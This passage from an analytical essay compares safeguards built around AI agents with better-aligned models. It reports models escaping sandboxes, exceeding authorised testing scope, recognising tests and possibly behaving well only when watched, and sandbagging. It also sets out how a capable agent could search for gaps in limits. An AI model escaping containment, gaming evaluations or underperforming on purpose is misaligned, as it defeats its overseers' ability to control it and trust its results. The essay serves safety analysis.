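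The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. There is good reason for this, because in an accident the model often has more context than the software around it. The refund agent has read a customer's threat to post a bad review, while the gateway receives only an order, a card and an amount. Only the model has the information to recognise that the $40 payment isn't for a faulty coat.

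Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for alignment. They want models to refuse requests for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements against either kind don't help. This is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open which safeguards belong where.

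### Guarantees, and who installs them

Even a model that has all the context may not act on it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, argue that a language model can't provide hard guarantees because its behaviour is probabilistic. They would put an ordinary program in charge of the model, much as an operating system controls what other programs may do. They criticise TrustAgent, in which an agent consults written safety rules, because the agent's own reasoning determines whether it follows them. They also criticise commercial toolkits that run checks outside the model, because those checks run only where a developer has remembered to add them. Their design would apply the checks automatically.

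This kind of guarantee covers only what is in the rule. For example, the gateway can guarantee that no refund exceeds $500, but not that the refunds are fair.

Someone also has to set up the rule at each company. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a forum essay from 2026, uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety work is finished once a developer has built the product. It makes a comparison with banking, for example, where US regulators responded to the financial crisis by making each bank responsible for the risk that its mathematical models are wrong, even if it bought them from someone else. The bank needs independent staff to challenge the models, and auditors to check that the staff do so.

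Figures in the same essay weaken the case for relying on deployers. About 70% of banking firms already use AI agents in some way, but fewer than 12% describe their AI governance as well defined and properly resourced.

Suppose 10,000 shops use the original refund agent and together can expect ten severe losses a day. If only 12% of them install a cap, they can still expect about nine. A model that makes a tenth as many severe errors would cut the number to one, because the developer can supply it to every shop at once. The cap would have to reach 90% of the shops to do as well. So one careful shop should begin with the cap, while a regulator responsible for all 10,000 might achieve more by pressing the developer for a better model. The regulator could also require the gateway's seller to switch the cap on by default, which might bring it to 90% of the shops without each of them having to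 act.

Supplying a model to every shop at once also spreads any flaw in it to all of them. Insurers already worry about this danger, which Singhal (2026) describes in *The Conscience Fallacy*.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a further reason not to depend on aligned models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If even one capable model is available without safeguards, anyone who wants to do harm can use it, however well other developers have trained theirs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences. They call for serious reform of institutions and want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. For example, a hospital that can keep working when its computers are down is safer whichever model an attacker uses, including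 models not yet built.

### What rules leave out

The case for better models starts from the fact that nobody can write a rule for every situation, as Singhal also argues. This matters less if the gateway refuses anything not expressly allowed.

Strict rules make an agent less useful. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, they stopped every attack but cut the number of completed tasks by at least a third. A company that loses a third of an agent's work will be tempted to loosen the rules, so a model that needs fewer of them is valuable even if its errors are no less harmful.

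Rules are also hard to write for actions that are each acceptable but harmful together. An agent with four tools has only six pairs to check, but an office agent with 50 has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and no company will examine them all. A model that understands why a customer's file should stay inside the company could avoid harmful combinations that nobody has written down.

Singhal repeats Perrow's argument that each added safeguard makes the system more complex and can open new paths to accidents. A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, mentions that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks.

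But Singhal doesn't conclude that developers should concentrate on the model. Singhal distinguishes security, where a component stays within the boundaries its owner set, from safety, where society accepts the remaining risk of the whole system. A model could obey its developer's policy perfectly and still be part of an unsafe system, because people wrote that policy in advance too. The objection that nobody can foresee every case therefore applies to rules trained into a model as well as to rules at the gateway. Training has the advantage only if the model learns the purpose behind the rules and applies it to new cases.

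Liability law can compensate people for some of the harm that rules fail to prevent, but not for a catastrophe. Korzekwa (2023) adds in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that the harm from advanced AI going wrong would fall almost entirely on outsiders.

### How far training has reduced one kind of misbehaviour

Better training can make a large difference. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in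 3.1%.

This is more than a twelvefold improvement in behaviour that limits are supposed to control, but the rate is still too high to do without the limits. An agent with a 3.1% chance of using each opening it meets has about an even chance of using at least one of the first 22. For Mythos 5, the chance would have been more than even after two openings.

The fall may also overstate how much the model has changed. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 could be just as willing as Mythos 5 to leave the sandbox and still score 3.1%, if it recognised 92% of the tests and behaved well in those, while Mythos 5 recognised none. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*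 that an early version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Those were different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result.

Claude Opus 5.5 said less often that it suspected a test but scored almost the same, 3.3%, which suggests that training explains much of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

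Researchers can produce this problem by accident. Korzekwa cites an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the software measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped copying themselves there, but kept getting faster everywhere else.

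### Whether limits can hold a capable model

The main objection to architectural safeguards is that engineers designed many of them for models that make mistakes, and a capable model might get around them. Korzekwa argued in 2023 that advanced AI would be hard to confine even during development, because it could exploit flaws in hardware or manipulate the people working on it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects AI agents smarter than any living person within a couple of years, with "capabilities we can't effectively constrain".

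In 2026, models being tested reached real outside systems, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

It isn't obvious whether to blame incidents on the limits placed on the models or the models themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress that described Anthropic's incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position Anthropic later walked back. In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic blames both, admitting a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' alignment. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

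These incidents are weaker evidence against limits than they seem. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and the UK institute had opened one on purpose for its own tests, so in neither case did a model have to break through a working barrier to get online. Mythos 5 then went beyond what the UK testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's agent got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. In all these cases the harm came during testing, before any deployer could have set limits. Korzekwa had warned that rules about deployment would come too late to prevent this, so the architecture around the strongest models has to begin inside the companies that build them.

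Capable models put more strain on limits, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to request a payment, and the gateway wrongly allows one of them to exceed the cap. An agent that mistakenly tries one at random each day will hit the gap about once every 1,000 days, while an agent that deliberately tries them all could find it in an afternoon.

The shop can suspend the agent after 20 refused requests, which would give a deliberate search a 2% chance of success. But a more capable agent may not need to search at random. If it can narrow the possibilities to 40, those 20 attempts give it a 50% chance.

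A better-behaved model can therefore be more likely to escape its sandbox if it is also more capable. Suppose a sandbox stops 99% of escape attempts. A model that tries in 39% of scenarios gets out in 0.39% of them. If its successor tries in only 3.1% but is skilled enough to succeed one time in five, it gets out in 0.62%. These success rates are invented, but the concern is realistic, since Kovacs reports that Mythos 5.2 also got better at finding vulnerabilities. Developers can use that skill to find and repair the holes in their own sandboxes first.

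Some limits lose less of their strength as models improve. A limit that removes a power altogether leaves a model much less to outwit than one that inspects each use of that power. For example, the shop could pay refunds from a separate account and have an employee put $75,000 into it each morning. To pay out more than the account holds, the agent would have to break into the bank or trick the employee into adding money.

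### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In August 2026, Anthropic, which uses both safeguards and alignment training, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

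Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

This judgement is awkward for both sides, because it attributes most of the safety to neither the architecture nor the training. The safety it describes also disappears as models improve. Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 that autumn, it called the model a "substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

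Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading agents had produced. If causing a catastrophe takes long, messy work in the real world, the models' weakness at open-ended tasks may protect us for a while. But escaping from a sandbox is a verifiable task, since an agent can tell at once whether it has worked, so the abilities that threaten containment may be among the faster ones to improve.

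### Where each approach works better

If a shop can cheaply undo its AI agent's errors, it can let the agent act and correct them afterwards, and a better model mainly saves money. But the shop can't undo the harm if the agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner. It can prevent this by not giving the agent access to addresses, which the agent doesn't need for refunds to a card. The shop can check this limit before the agent serves any customers. To trust the model instead, it would need a long record, and some of the failures in that record would be disasters. Limits therefore tend to have the advantage over better models when harm is irreversible.

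The exception is work in which waiting also does irreversible harm. A hospital agent that decides when to wake a doctor can't put off an uncertain case until morning, but if it calls about every patient, the doctor may stop responding. No threshold for calling is safe for every patient, so the outcome depends heavily on how good the model's judgement is.

Limits are also most useful where they cap the loss. With $75,000 in the account, the shop can lose at most that much to bad refunds in a day, whatever the model does. Losses from an agent that writes software for thousands of businesses have no similar cap, because every copy may contain the same error. Reviewers can test the software before release, but they will miss some faults, so a model that makes fewer of them helps a great deal.

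For biological weapons, it makes sense to use both approaches, because the loss that gets past the first safeguard could still be enormous. This differs from the shop's situation, where a better model saves less than it costs once the cap is installed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the physical steps of making a biological weapon are much harder than getting the information. Controls on materials and laboratories can therefore help regardless of which model somebody uses. But models have improved since then. Dario Amodei, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, reports "concerning results" from trials of how much models help with biological work, and Anthropic has put strong safeguards on its own models.

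Architecture and better models both help less when harm is hard to detect, because reviewers can only stop what they notice and developers can't deliberately train away a fault they haven't found. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents, from January 2026, only in August, because its first search had missed a set of records. It then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The search found the known incidents again and no others as serious. Good records made this search possible months later, which is an advantage of architecture. But the result depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

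Records help much less if every action looks acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. No spending cap or permission list would catch this, because the model does only what it is allowed to do. The harm depends almost entirely on the model's alignment, which developers can't yet verify well. A company can reduce its risk by having people or other models repeat a sample of the work, or by not giving the model work whose quality nobody can judge.

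The hardest case is a system that seeks to cause harm. It can look for gaps in its limits and conceal what it finds, whereas an error-prone system runs into them only by chance. Training that makes a harm-seeking system less likely helps more than adding another check of the same kind, because it removes the search for gaps rather than closing one of them. If a capable system already seeks harm, training has failed and only the limits are left. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model were misaligned in every context and nobody knew.

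Improving models matters most for preventing systems that seek harm, while architectural limits are most important if such a system arises anyway. Restricting a system of modest ability to an account with little money and no access to other systems may be enough. To have a sound basis for deploying a far more capable model, a developer would need good evidence both that it doesn't seek harm and that its limits would hold if it did.
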